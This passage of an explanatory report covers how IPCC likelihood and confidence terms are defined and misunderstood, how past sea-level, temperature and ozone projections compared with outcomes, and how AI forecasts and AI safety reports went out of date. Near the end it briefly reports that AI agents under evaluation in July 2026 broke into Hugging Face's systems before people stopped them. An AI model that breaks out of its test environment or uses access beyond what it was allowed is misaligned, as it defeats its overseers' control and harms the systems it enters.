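| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Additional terms that authors may use where appropriate.

The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely, and "likely" means a probability of at least about 66%. Authors who know more should give the probability itself, such as 90–95%. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they have no idea. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can omit the rating, as the IPCC did in 2021 when it stated as fact that people have warmed the planet.

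Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest, but do not require, that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. This is an easy way to keep the experts' errors from becoming more alike.

### Climate sensitivity as an example

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming the world would eventually reach if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C. The 2013 report had given a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C.

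The likely range means an assessed chance of at least 66% that the true value is between 2.5 and 4°C. If the remaining chance, up to 34%, splits evenly between the two sides, there is up to about one chance in six that the sensitivity is above 4°C. The very likely range leaves up to 10% outside, or up to one chance in twenty above 5°C on the same assumption. People insure their houses against much smaller risks. A legislator who takes "2.5 to 4 degrees" as the limits of what could happen would be badly misled, since the worst damage would come from values above the range.

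The assessment also assigns high confidence to the 2°C end of the very likely range but only medium confidence to the 5°C end, because it could not rule out higher values. A witness who quotes the range without these confidence levels omits the more worrying uncertainty, which is that the value could be above 5°C.

Projections of future temperature also depend on an assumed path of emissions. In the highest of the 2021 report's main emissions scenarios, the world would very likely be 3.3–5.7°C warmer at the end of this century than in the late nineteenth. In one of the low scenarios, the range is 1.3–2.4°C. The IPCC does not say how probable each scenario is, so "very likely" applies only if emissions follow that path. A witness who leaves out this condition is predicting what governments and companies will do, as well as how the climate will respond.

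Witnesses can also go wrong by joining findings together. Suppose that findings $A$ and $B$ are both "likely", that each has the minimum probability of 66%, and that they are independent. The probability that both are true is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B) = 0.66 \times 0.66 \approx 0.44.$$

The combined claim is therefore only "about as likely as not", although each half is "likely". The chance that all five steps of a similar story are right could be as low as one in eight. If the findings are not independent, the joint probability of two of them can be anywhere from 32% to 66%. Many climate findings depend on each other, since high climate sensitivity would make several kinds of damage more probable at once, so the 44% that assumes independence will often be too low. But the witness cannot work out the correct figure from the two ratings, and should either cite the report's own assessment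 of the combination or present the findings separately.

### How the rules changed

The anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly, in *Uncertainty*, traces the vocabulary back to the first assessment in 1990, when only the working group on physical science used such formal wording. The working group on climate impacts added confidence ratings in the second assessment. For the third, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider (2000) wrote the first guidance meant for all authors, with five confidence levels, each standing for a range of probabilities. The impacts group adopted these levels, while the physical scientists preferred a scale of likelihood. The third working group, mostly economists and other social scientists who assess ways of cutting emissions, hardly used the guidance.

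IPCC (2005), the guidance for the 2007 reports, gave authors separate scales for evidence and agreement, for confidence, and for likelihood. It changed the numbers assigned to the confidence levels, and the 2010 note removed those numbers.

| Level | 2001 impacts report | 2007 reports | Reports since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high confidence | 95% or more | at least 9 chances in 10 | no number |
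| High confidence | 67–95% | about 8 in 10 | no number |
| Medium confidence | 33–67% | about 5 in 10 | no number |
| Low confidence | 5–33% | about 2 in 10 | no number |
| Very low confidence | 5% or less | less than 1 in 10 | no number |

The IPCC dropped the numbers from its confidence scale after a 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. The council found that the working groups had applied the 2005 guidance inconsistently, according to Understanding Uncertainty, a website about probability. It also objected to using the confidence scale to put probabilities on vaguely defined outcomes. If a report gives an 80% chance that "climate change will affect water supplies", for example, nobody can say what would count as the other 20%. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), which compares the old and new guidance, explains that confidence would now be a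 qualitative summary of evidence and agreement.

This was probably the right decision, but it made old and new reports harder to compare. The IPCC's 2013 report acknowledged this in a passage reposted by GreenFacts, a website that summarises scientific reports. If a finding went from "high confidence" in 2007 to "medium confidence" in 2013, the evidence may have weakened, or the authors may only have applied a different rule. A witness who wants to show a trend should check the chapters for the reason.

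The sixth assessment, which includes the 2021 report, used the 2010 note again. The note was still the reference in February 2026, when a committee of scientists prepared IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for two workshops on the methods of the seventh assessment. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, propose an update for one kind of evidence, studies of what past climate policies achieved. They argue that confidence statements often come from expert judgement rather than from a process that others could repeat. They would base the ratings on systematic reviews, which search and appraise the literature by a published method. Mastrandrea, who was first author on the 2010 note, also co-wrote the proposal.

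There may still be time to adopt such changes, because governments have not yet decided when the next IPCC reports should appear. They put off that question again in early December 2026, when they agreed on a 2027 budget after failing to do so in October, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

### What readers understand

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have run the best-known tests of whether readers understand these terms as the IPCC intends. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 people to read sentences from the 2007 reports and say what probability each one conveyed. Some participants saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

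When the sentence included no numbers, the average answer was closer to two in three than to nine in ten for "very likely", and closer to one in three than to one in ten for "very unlikely". Having the table at hand made little difference, presumably because few people look up a word they think they already know.

Averages exaggerate the problem somewhat. When the correct answer is between 90 and 100%, careless readers can make large errors only by answering too low, which pulls the average down. But if some readers correctly answered 95% and the rest picked numbers at random, averaging 50%, two-thirds of readers would have to be guessing to bring the overall average down to 65%. That much guessing is hard to believe, so many readers must understand the words as weaker than the IPCC intends.

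This makes well-supported findings sound weaker and remote dangers sound more probable, so the vocabulary alone does not make all testimony more cautious or all testimony more alarming. Listeners who hear that a finding is "very likely" may think there is one chance in three that it is wrong. The IPCC has judged it very unlikely that the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, which carries heat northwards, will collapse this century. A listener who takes "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three will be far more alarmed than the IPCC was.

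*Effective Communication of Uncertainty in the IPCC Reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) repeated the test with a national sample of more than 500 American adults and found that answers again shifted towards the middle of the probability scale. The answers also varied with people's political ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Some participants may have given their own estimate of the outcome's probability, although they were asked what the sentence meant. At a hearing, a sceptical member and a worried one can therefore each take "likely" as confirming their own opinion.

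The largest test, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), covered more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One group could consult the IPCC's table, and the other saw the numerical range beside each term. People in the first group again gave answers too close to 50%. The printed ranges brought answers closer to the IPCC's meanings and helped people distinguish between terms such as "likely" and "very likely". They also reduced the differences between languages, which matters for a panel whose reports go to 195 governments.

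Stating the numerical range beside each likelihood term adds only a few characters per sentence, yet the IPCC has only partly adopted this remedy. The InterAcademy Council had recommended stating likelihood in numbers as well as words, and the IPCC promised to highlight the definitions more often. But the 2021 summary for policymakers still defined the terms in a footnote, which is much like giving readers a table of definitions. This choice is defensible because a summary that repeated "(66–100%)" in every other line would be tiresome to read and might suggest more precision than the authors have. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, an article on the 2014 impacts report, doubted that the calibrated wording was making things much clearer.

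Budescu's participants were members of the public. Legislators have staff who can look up the definitions, and a member who has sat through several climate hearings may already know them. But people in an experiment can reread a sentence, whereas a committee hears it once. The 2010 note also mentions evidence that readers interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, and witnesses at hearings mostly talk about serious consequences.

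### What authors mean by the words

If report authors used the terms consistently, a witness could at least be sure what they meant. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2018 survey that tested this consistency among experts contributing to the sixth assessment. Of those invited, 346 opened the survey, but many skipped questions, and some results come from about 150 people.

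The experts gave a probability range for "likely" and for "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. They did this once for the phrases alone and once for sentences from IPCC reports. Kause and colleagues counted a range as accurate if it fell within the range in the 2010 note.

| Phrase | Ranges that fitted the note |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
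| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

Fewer than one expert in ten matched the note on all eight questions. The test was strict, since an expert who answered 60–80% for "likely" scored no better than one who answered 10–20%. The low scores for medium confidence are also hard to call mistakes. The experts gave wider ranges, closer to 50%, when confidence was lower, which is reasonable if the evidence is weaker. The note does not say that confidence should change the numbers, but it discourages authors from giving a likelihood for an event when their confidence is only medium. The experts were therefore interpreting a combination that it does not handle well.

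Even with high confidence, though, half of the ranges for "likely" did not fit. The vocabulary is easy to get wrong. At one point, Kause and colleagues' own paper gives the range for "likely", 66–100%, as the range for "very likely".

In line with the note, experts in the survey also assigned higher confidence when evidence and agreement were stronger, but they gave somewhat more weight to evidence. When evidence is weak and agreement is low, the note instructs authors to describe the two separately and assign no confidence level, but only 12% of the experts declined to assign one in such cases.

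Among physical scientists, 87% called themselves familiar or very familiar with the note, compared with 64% of social scientists and engineers. The size of the gap is uncertain because the first figure comes from only 16 people. Its direction fits the history, since the likelihood scale came from the physical scientists and the social scientists were the last to adopt any common wording.

In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood examined the IPCC's special reports and interviewed authors. Some treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable. Others took confidence as a judgement of the quality of the likelihood estimate, which is closer to the IPCC's guidance note. Two chapters can therefore use the same phrase with slightly different meanings, and only the traceable account would show the difference.

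IPCC authors have nonetheless come to use the vocabulary more. Mach and colleagues (2017), who include former IPCC authors and staff, found that calibrated terms became more frequent and more varied between the fourth and fifth assessments. Janzwood found a further increase in the special reports of the sixth assessment. The guidance explains part of this growth. O'Reilly suggests that authors also add ratings because they expect government delegates to ask for them, sometimes as a way of delaying approval.

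It is less clear whether the ratings are too cautious. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) counted the ratings in the IPCC's 2013 report on the physical science. The average confidence level was medium, and the average likelihood was only "likely" or "unlikely". They called this tone remarkably conservative and blamed the IPCC's guidance, the complexity of the science and pressure from political debate.

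The count does not prove their case. Scientists know less about clouds, so a report that covers clouds and regional rainfall as well as the global temperature should contain many medium ratings. Showing conservatism would require comparing the ratings with the evidence behind them or with what happened later. Earlier research cited by Kause and colleagues found that the use of high confidence ratings has grown since 1990. That trend does not prove boldness either, because under the note, authors should keep "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern. Many weak findings therefore never appear with a rating, so the rated findings look stronger as a group than the research does.

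### Objections to the scales

Critics complain that the confidence and likelihood scales measure the same thing. If the authors think an outcome 90% probable, that number should already include their doubts about the evidence, so it is hard to see what "medium confidence" adds.

Two coins show how confidence differs from probability. The first has been tossed thousands of times and found fair. The second is bent and has never been tossed. As far as anyone can tell, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, but confidence in that figure is high for the first coin and low for the second. Suppose each coin now gives eight heads in ten tosses. The estimate for the first coin hardly moves. For the bent coin, if every possible bias was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of heads rises to $(8+1)/(10+2)$, or 75%. Confidence thus indicates how far a probability may move with new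 evidence, which matters to a legislator choosing between acting now and waiting for more research.

The distinction between likelihood and confidence is sound, but the IPCC's wording makes it hard to see. A committee that hears "very likely, with medium confidence" might reasonably think the witness is hedging. It would be clearer to say that the IPCC puts the chance at 90% or more but thinks new research could change the figure.

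In *An Evaluation of the Treatment of Risk and Uncertainties in the IPCC Reports on Climate Change* (2015), Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn object on more theoretical grounds that the 2010 note defines risk too narrowly, as a function of probability and consequence, and that the reports do not define their concepts precisely enough. One difficulty is that "probability" has more than one meaning. The chance of rain on a June day can be a frequency, because there have been many June days. Climate sensitivity has one true value, so a 66% chance that it lies between 2.5 and 4°C can only express how strongly the evidence supports that range. A reader who mistakes the number for a measured frequency will think it more objective than it is.

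For its sixth assessment, the IPCC defined risk more broadly, as the potential for adverse consequences, which answers part of the criticism. Practical users can also reply that the terms need only be clear enough to support a decision. That is fair for a planner who wants a range for sea level, but less convincing when an opposing lawyer or witness asks how the authors arrived at 66%, because the answer often includes judgement. The February 2026 background document states that the ratings require human judgement and draw on expert knowledge that "may not yet be published". Nobody outside the team can check unpublished knowledge, so some ratings are less traceable than promised in the note.

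O'Reilly objects that if every key finding needs a rating, research that authors cannot grade tends not to become a key finding. She has in mind interpretive social science, small-scale studies of particular communities, and Indigenous knowledge, all of which may contain useful information about how people adapt. Some experts in Kause and colleagues' survey felt the same difficulty. One asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

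Defenders can point out that the note does not require a number. Authors can describe evidence and agreement in words, and several methods exist for grading qualitative research. The IPCC also held one of its February 2026 workshops on Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge. The workshop's report, IPCC (2026), was ready in June, but the panel has not endorsed its recommendations. A legislature would probably be wrong to give an ungraded finding the same weight as a graded one. The complaint is stronger when it concerns danger rather than fairness, because authors may also omit an outcome that would be disastrous but is hard to quantify. The 2007 report, for example, left rapid ice flow out of its figures for sea-level rise. In response, the 2010 note encourages authors to report on extreme outcomes, in words if they have no numbers.

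### Ozone assessments and plain numbers

The ozone assessments mostly don't use a formal scale for uncertainty. They give estimates with ranges, state the conditions those estimates depend on, and explain the doubts in prose. For example, the Ozone Trends Panel called man-made chlorine "primarily" responsible for the Antarctic hole without giving a probability.

Ranges and conditions work well in ozone reports partly because the subject is narrower. Scientists can measure ozone and chlorine directly, and the main readers are delegates who have followed one treaty for years. The IPCC covers subjects from cloud physics to crop insurance, and without common terms its scientists would describe their doubts in many different ways. Still, ranges and conditions are easier to repeat correctly at a hearing than ratings are. The drawback is that when an ozone report does use a word like "likely", a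 witness should not assume that it has the IPCC's meaning, and the same is true of reports on AI.

### Reading a finding aloud

Budescu's results suggest that a witness should state the word and the number in the same sentence. A table in an appendix to the written testimony is not enough. The witness should then give the confidence level, so that the committee knows how settled the estimate is, and cite the paragraph of the report, so that staff can check it and an opponent cannot claim that the witness made it up.

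A witness on climate sensitivity could say that, according to the IPCC's 2021 report, doubling carbon dioxide would very likely warm the world by 2 to 5°C in the long run, and explain that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. The witness could add that the report assigns high confidence to the lower figure and medium confidence to the upper one, and cite paragraph A.4.4 of its summary for policymakers.

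This takes about twenty seconds to say. If there is time for one more sentence, the witness should probably add that there is up to a 10% chance of a value outside the range. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend giving both probabilities because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. If a member asks whether the warming could exceed 5°C, the witness can answer from the same paragraph that it could, and that the authors are less sure about the upper end of the range than the lower.

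## Checking old assessments against what happened

A witness can quote an assessment correctly and still mislead a committee if the assessment is wrong. Richard Tol told the House in 2014 that the IPCC's authors leaned towards alarm, while other scientists think they are too cautious. Enough years have passed to compare many of the old projections with measurements.

### The least-drama argument

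James Hansen's 1988 testimony went further than most of his colleagues would have gone. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) suggested that "scientific reticence" was keeping scientists from warning people about a potentially large rise in sea level. He thought delay was dangerous because the climate system responds slowly, so by the time the rise was obvious it could be beyond control. He proposed another panel, in which leading scientists would hear the evidence and promptly write a report in plain language.

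In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) hypothesize that scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one, and therefore err "on the side of least drama". One of the four, Michael Oppenheimer, had led IPCC chapters and defended its procedures at the 2014 hearing, so the criticism comes partly from an insider.

Brysse and colleagues start from reviews that had compared IPCC projections with later data and found more underestimates than overestimates. They attribute this pattern to the restraint that scientists expect of one another, which makes an alarming claim more embarrassing than a bland one if both turn out false. A general fear of being wrong would not explain the pattern, because it should make scientists as wary of guessing too low as of guessing too high. Brysse and colleagues compare this restraint to the statistical convention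 of requiring 95% confidence before announcing an effect, which keeps false findings rare but misses some real effects.

Some assessment authors said much the same in interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses about the future climate were often bleaker than those in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two of those reports, thought that every IPCC report had underplayed the more extreme possibilities.

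Ozone researchers had a particular reason to be careful. In 1992, NASA used measurements of reactive chlorine to warn of a possible Arctic ozone hole, but the hole did not form because the late winter was too warm for the clouds on which some of the key reactions take place. After newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, a spokesman said that it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, the Arctic did lose about as much ozone as the Antarctic does in some years.

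Brysse and colleagues argue that political attacks can't be the whole explanation, because geologists also resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, and no industry had a stake in that question. This shows that scientists can be slow to accept dramatic ideas even when they aren't under political attack. But they have also rejected many dramatic ideas that were false, so one famous mistake does not show that they are too sceptical on average.

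### Sea level in the 2001 and 2007 reports

Most of the evidence for the charge that assessments were too cautious comes from sea level. The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into it. Scientists can calculate the expansion fairly well. Ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica is harder to calculate, because glaciers there can speed up when floating ice in front of them breaks away or when meltwater lubricates the ground beneath them.

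The 2001 report of the IPCC's *Working Group I* projected that sea level would rise 9–88 cm between 1990 and 2100, with a central value of 48 cm. The projection made no allowance for instability in the West Antarctic ice sheet, and the report described a major loss of ice there as very unlikely this century. Its estimates of the known causes of sea-level rise between 1910 and 1990 added up to about 0.7 mm a year, but tide gauges had recorded 1–2 mm, so the same methods could easily underestimate the future rise too.

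The next report, IPCC (2007), projected a sea level rise of 18–59 cm by the 2090s relative to 1980–1999. The upper limit in the 2001 report was 88 cm, but the two reports defined their ranges differently, and most of the difference disappears when the 2001 figure is put on the same basis. Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer in the German delegation that helped approve the 2007 summary, explained this on RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, after some newspapers mistakenly reported that the IPCC had cut its upper limit.

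| Adjustment to the 2001 figure | Upper end of the range |
|---|---|
| None (as published, for 2100) | 88 cm |
| Remove the extra allowance for uncertainty about land ice | 70 cm |
| Stop at 2095, the middle of the later report's final decade | 65 cm |
| Use a 90% range instead of a 95% range | about 62 cm |

By 2007, satellites had shown glaciers speeding up in both Greenland and West Antarctica, but the assessors could not model the process. According to Brysse and colleagues, they could have used the existing ice models with a warning, published the results of several rough methods, or presented their total as a probable minimum. Instead they assumed that the recent extra flow of ice into the sea "will persist unchanged", which added about 3.5 cm to projected sea level rise over 110 years.

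They explained this in the text, writing that the upper limit would rise by another 10–20 cm if ice flow sped up in step with temperature, and that they could not rule out a larger increase. They declined to say how likely this was. Several later told interviewers that it had been the best judgement possible at the time, because the rough methods were too new to have passed peer review. That is a reasonable defence of the text, but anyone who read only the table would have taken 59 cm for the worst case.

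The German delegation had proposed removing ice flow from the table and discussing it separately. This would have lowered the published numbers slightly but made it obvious that something was missing. According to Rahmstorf, no other delegation supported the idea.

The sea-level projections looked low at first. Brysse and colleagues cite a comparison in which the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the 2001 report had projected less than 2 mm. The models behind the 2007 report also gave too small a rise for 1961–2003, 1.2 mm a year against a measured 1.8 mm. Under a middle scenario for emissions, that report projected a rise of 3.8 mm a year in the 2090s. The measured average since 2018 is already about 3.8 mm a year, roughly seven decades early. This recent figure covers only a few years and could be anywhere from 3.0 to 4.7 mm, but even at the low end, the rate would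 have to increase by only 0.8 mm a year to reach the one projected for the 2090s.

An older report was more accurate. In 1996, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by almost 8 cm over the following 30 years, and it rose by 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The researchers, Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf, also found that the IPCC had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm. It must therefore have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 cm, which partly offset that error. The errors may not keep offsetting each other, because ice loss can accelerate much more than the expansion of warming seawater can.

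### Putting the worst case back in

*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) compared the IPCC's figures with a database of 74 studies. Most of the studies' upper estimates for high emissions were above the IPCC's. The studies' upper estimates fell from between 1.3 and 1.8 m in the 1980s to between 0.6 and 0.9 m in 2007, then spread out to between 0.5 and 2.5 m after 2013. Garner and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be "negative learning", in which new research leads scientists away from an earlier answer that was closer to the truth.

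They see signs of the least-drama bias in the IPCC's lower figures, but acknowledge that some of the gap comes from definitions. In 2013, the IPCC gave a "likely" range of 0.52–0.98 m by 2100 for its highest emissions scenario, which leaves up to about a 17% chance of a larger rise. Many other studies reported a value with only a 5% chance of being exceeded. In a bell-shaped distribution, the 83rd percentile lies 0.95 standard deviations above the middle and the 95th lies 1.64 above it. The IPCC's equivalent of the other studies' upper figure would then be

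$$0.75 + 0.23 \times \frac{1.64}{0.95} \approx 1.15 \text{ m}.$$

So definitions account for about 17 cm of the difference, far too little to explain an estimate of 2.5 m. Most studies with estimates that high assumed that parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could collapse quickly, a possibility the IPCC had mentioned in the text but left out of the range.

The 2013 report did include faster ice flow, which is the main reason its projections were higher than the 2007 report's. Slangen et al. (2022) found the 2013 projections highly consistent with measurements since 2007, so the accusation of being too cautious is weaker for this report, at least over a short period.

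In 2021, the IPCC also included the extreme case in its summary for policymakers. It said that under very high emissions, a sea level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes", as quoted by RealClimate. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on a probability. O'Reilly points out that planners still need such a figure, because levees for the middle of the range are very different from levees for the top. But people could misquote it as a forecast. A witness who told a committee that the IPCC expects 2 m would be making the opposite mistake from the one newspapers made in 2007.

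### The temperature record

Global temperature projections have done much better. Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and Schmidt (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the first four IPCC reports. Ten matched the warming that followed, within the uncertainties.

A temperature projection combines an assumption about future emissions with a calculation of how the climate will respond. To test the calculation alone, the researchers compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap. For a warming of $\Delta T$ and a change in forcing of $\Delta F$, this is

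$$R = \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}.$$

On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 was too warm, largely because he had assumed more methane and CFCs than the atmosphere turned out to hold. The Montreal Protocol, which one assessment had helped bring about, prevented much of the CFC increase he had assumed.

The adjustment is fair to climate scientists, who cannot be expected to predict treaties, but it is less relevant to a legislator, who heard the unadjusted projection. Even by the stricter standard, not all the errors were on the side of caution. The IPCC's 1990 report predicted more warming than occurred, and Brysse and colleagues accept that its later temperature projections were roughly right. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate scientist Alexis Berg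 disputed the claim that the field had badly underestimated the problem, and said that scientists had made "broadly consistent projections" since at least the 1980s.

### The Himalayan date and the Antarctic hole

The IPCC's most notorious error exaggerated how fast the Himalayan glaciers would melt. In the Asia chapter of its 2007 report on climate impacts, the IPCC wrote that they were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. No research supported this, and much of that ice is far too thick to melt in under 30 years. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which relied on a magazine's account of one glaciologist's remarks. An older paper gives the year 2350 for a related estimate, so somebody may have put the digits in the wrong order. The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010, and the InterAcademy Council's review followed.

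The least-drama hypothesis does not predict this mistake, but it mainly concerns the IPCC's physical science reports. The glacier date came from the working group on impacts, which uses a wider range of sources. It appeared in one regional chapter and not in the summary that governments approve, so a witness might have repeated it after searching the full report for a striking fact, but not by quoting only the summary.

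The ozone models failed in the other direction. Shanklin and two colleagues reported in 1985 that October ozone over their Antarctic station was about a third lower than in the 1960s, a loss that nobody using the models had foreseen. The models included reactions between gases but not those on the surface of cloud particles. Clouds form in the stratosphere in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their particles convert chlorine from inactive compounds into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors.

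The ozone modellers missed the hole mainly because they did not know about the cloud reactions, rather than out of caution. In its 2007 sea-level projections, by contrast, the IPCC knew that ice flow was speeding up and chose not to estimate how far it would go. A committee can ask an expert what a projection leaves out. It would have received a useful answer about the ice, but the same question about ozone in 1984 would not have revealed the hole.

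### Which quantities to count

People can pick examples to show that assessments are cautious, such as sea level and the ozone hole, or to show the opposite, such as the glaciers and the 1990 temperature projection. Brysse and colleagues drew on earlier reviews to get a broader sample. One of these, from 2009, found that sea level, ice-sheet loss, ocean warming, Arctic sea ice, rainfall in wet regions and carbon dioxide emissions were all at or beyond the upper end of what scientists had expected.

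This evidence is weaker than it sounds. If each estimate was as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that $k$ independent estimates would all be too low is $2^{-k}$, or one in 64 for six quantities. But a warmer ocean both expands and melts ice, so three of the six are nearly one test. The chance is one in 16 with four independent tests, and one in eight with three. It is higher still if the reviewers chose to write about these quantities because they had already noticed the surprises.

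The result of the comparison also depends on its end date. Arctic sea ice set record lows in 2007 and 2012, shortly before the reviews and the least-drama paper came out. No summer up to 2025 broke the 2012 record, so the same comparison would look less dramatic with another decade of data.

The IPCC's central estimates of temperature have been good. The clearest evidence of caution is in its upper limits for sea level, where the authors gave no number for a danger they knew about. A legislator can therefore rely on the IPCC for the most probable amount of warming, but should be more careful about treating the top of a range as the worst that could happen.

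### Forecasts of AI

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

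The errors were largest in mathematics. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and considered himself more bullish than most. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

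Forecasts about the economy were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. As with the climate, the size of the error depends on which quantity is being forecast, and someone who checked only the economic forecasts would have found little caution in them.

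Fear of ridicule may have held some people back. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics, the psychologist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But forecasters can also underestimate progress without any bias against dramatic predictions, as Todd's explanation of his own errors shows. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the benchmarks. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it doubles the chance of solving a problem, which is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

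AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. The website grades the "loudest public predictions" about AI. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true. The other four were too optimistic about AI, including a prediction that it would make radiologists obsolete. Five forecasts are too few to prove anything, and the site chose them for being loud. Todd relied more on surveys and panels, where the typical answer is cautious. An AI assessment is also the work of a panel, so his results are probably the better guide to how its forecasts would err.

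### How quickly the AI reports went out of date

The International AI Safety Report makes few forecasts. It mostly describes what AI can do at the time of writing, so checking it means seeing how long those descriptions stay accurate.

Writing on the first International AI Safety Report ended in early December 2024, and the report was published at the end of January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better than any earlier one on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note about it at the front of the report. Even on the day of publication, a witness who relied on the report but skipped that note would have given an outdated account of AI.

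The February 2026 edition stated that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" means an 80% success rate in tests by METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can handle. Todd reports that in METR's tests at the same success rate, agents could handle three-hour tasks in April 2026, which most forecasters had not expected before the end of the year, and that they seemed on track to reach six hours by December.

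This is a sixfold increase within about five months of the results the authors had used. At the older trend, a doubling roughly every seven months, half an hour would have become only about 50 minutes. METR revised its task set in January 2026, so some of the jump may come from the new test, but probably not most of it.

The half-hour figure was correct, but it was based on a cautious measure. At a 50% success rate, the best agents of late 2025 could already handle tasks of several hours. The cautious measure is defensible because an employer cares whether the work gets done. But a witness who repeated the figure at a hearing in the autumn of 2026 would have understated what agents could do by a factor of at least six, mainly because the figure was old.

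The same edition reported that leading AI systems had achieved gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That remains true, but it is no longer very informative to a legislator, because a gold medal is close to the top of the scale. FrontierMath is a better gauge of the change, and scores on it more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026.

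A statement about danger is harder to check. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report described broad agreement among experts that current AI lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The second edition again said that current systems lacked them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. People stopped them, so by the report's definition the incident didn't contradict the statement. But a legislator could easily have taken the statement to mean that AI agents would stay inside their test environments, which was false by July.

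If a panel is too cautious, readers should adjust its estimates in the direction of its past errors, as coastal planners might do with the 2007 sea-level range, but if a report is merely old, they need a newer measurement. For a quantity that doubles every $d$ months, a figure that was right at the cut-off is too low by a factor of $2^{m/d}$ after $m$ months. With a doubling time of seven months, the factor is 3.3 after a year.

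By comparison, the sea rises about 2 mm in seven months. A witness can quote the IPCC's 2021 sea-level projections without worrying much about their age, but should give the cut-off date with any figure from an AI report and check whether an interim update has replaced the figure.

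## How agreement is reached and what happens to dissent

The draft of the IPCC's 2021 summary submitted to governments did not contain the word "unequivocally" in its sentence on the human cause of warming. Several governments asked for the word at the approval meeting, and Saudi Arabia tried to keep it out. A hostile committee member could therefore ask a witness whether politicians wrote the sentence. There is a good answer, but the witness has to know what delegates and authors do at such a meeting.

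### The approval meeting of 2021

*Summary of the 54th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Bansard, Eni-ibukun and Davenport, 2021) is a record of the meeting by a news service that covers environmental negotiations. About 300 delegates met online from 26 July to 6 August and went through the summary of the physical science report line by line. The scientists who wrote the report had already dealt with nearly 75,000 comments on it and more than 3,000 on the summary.

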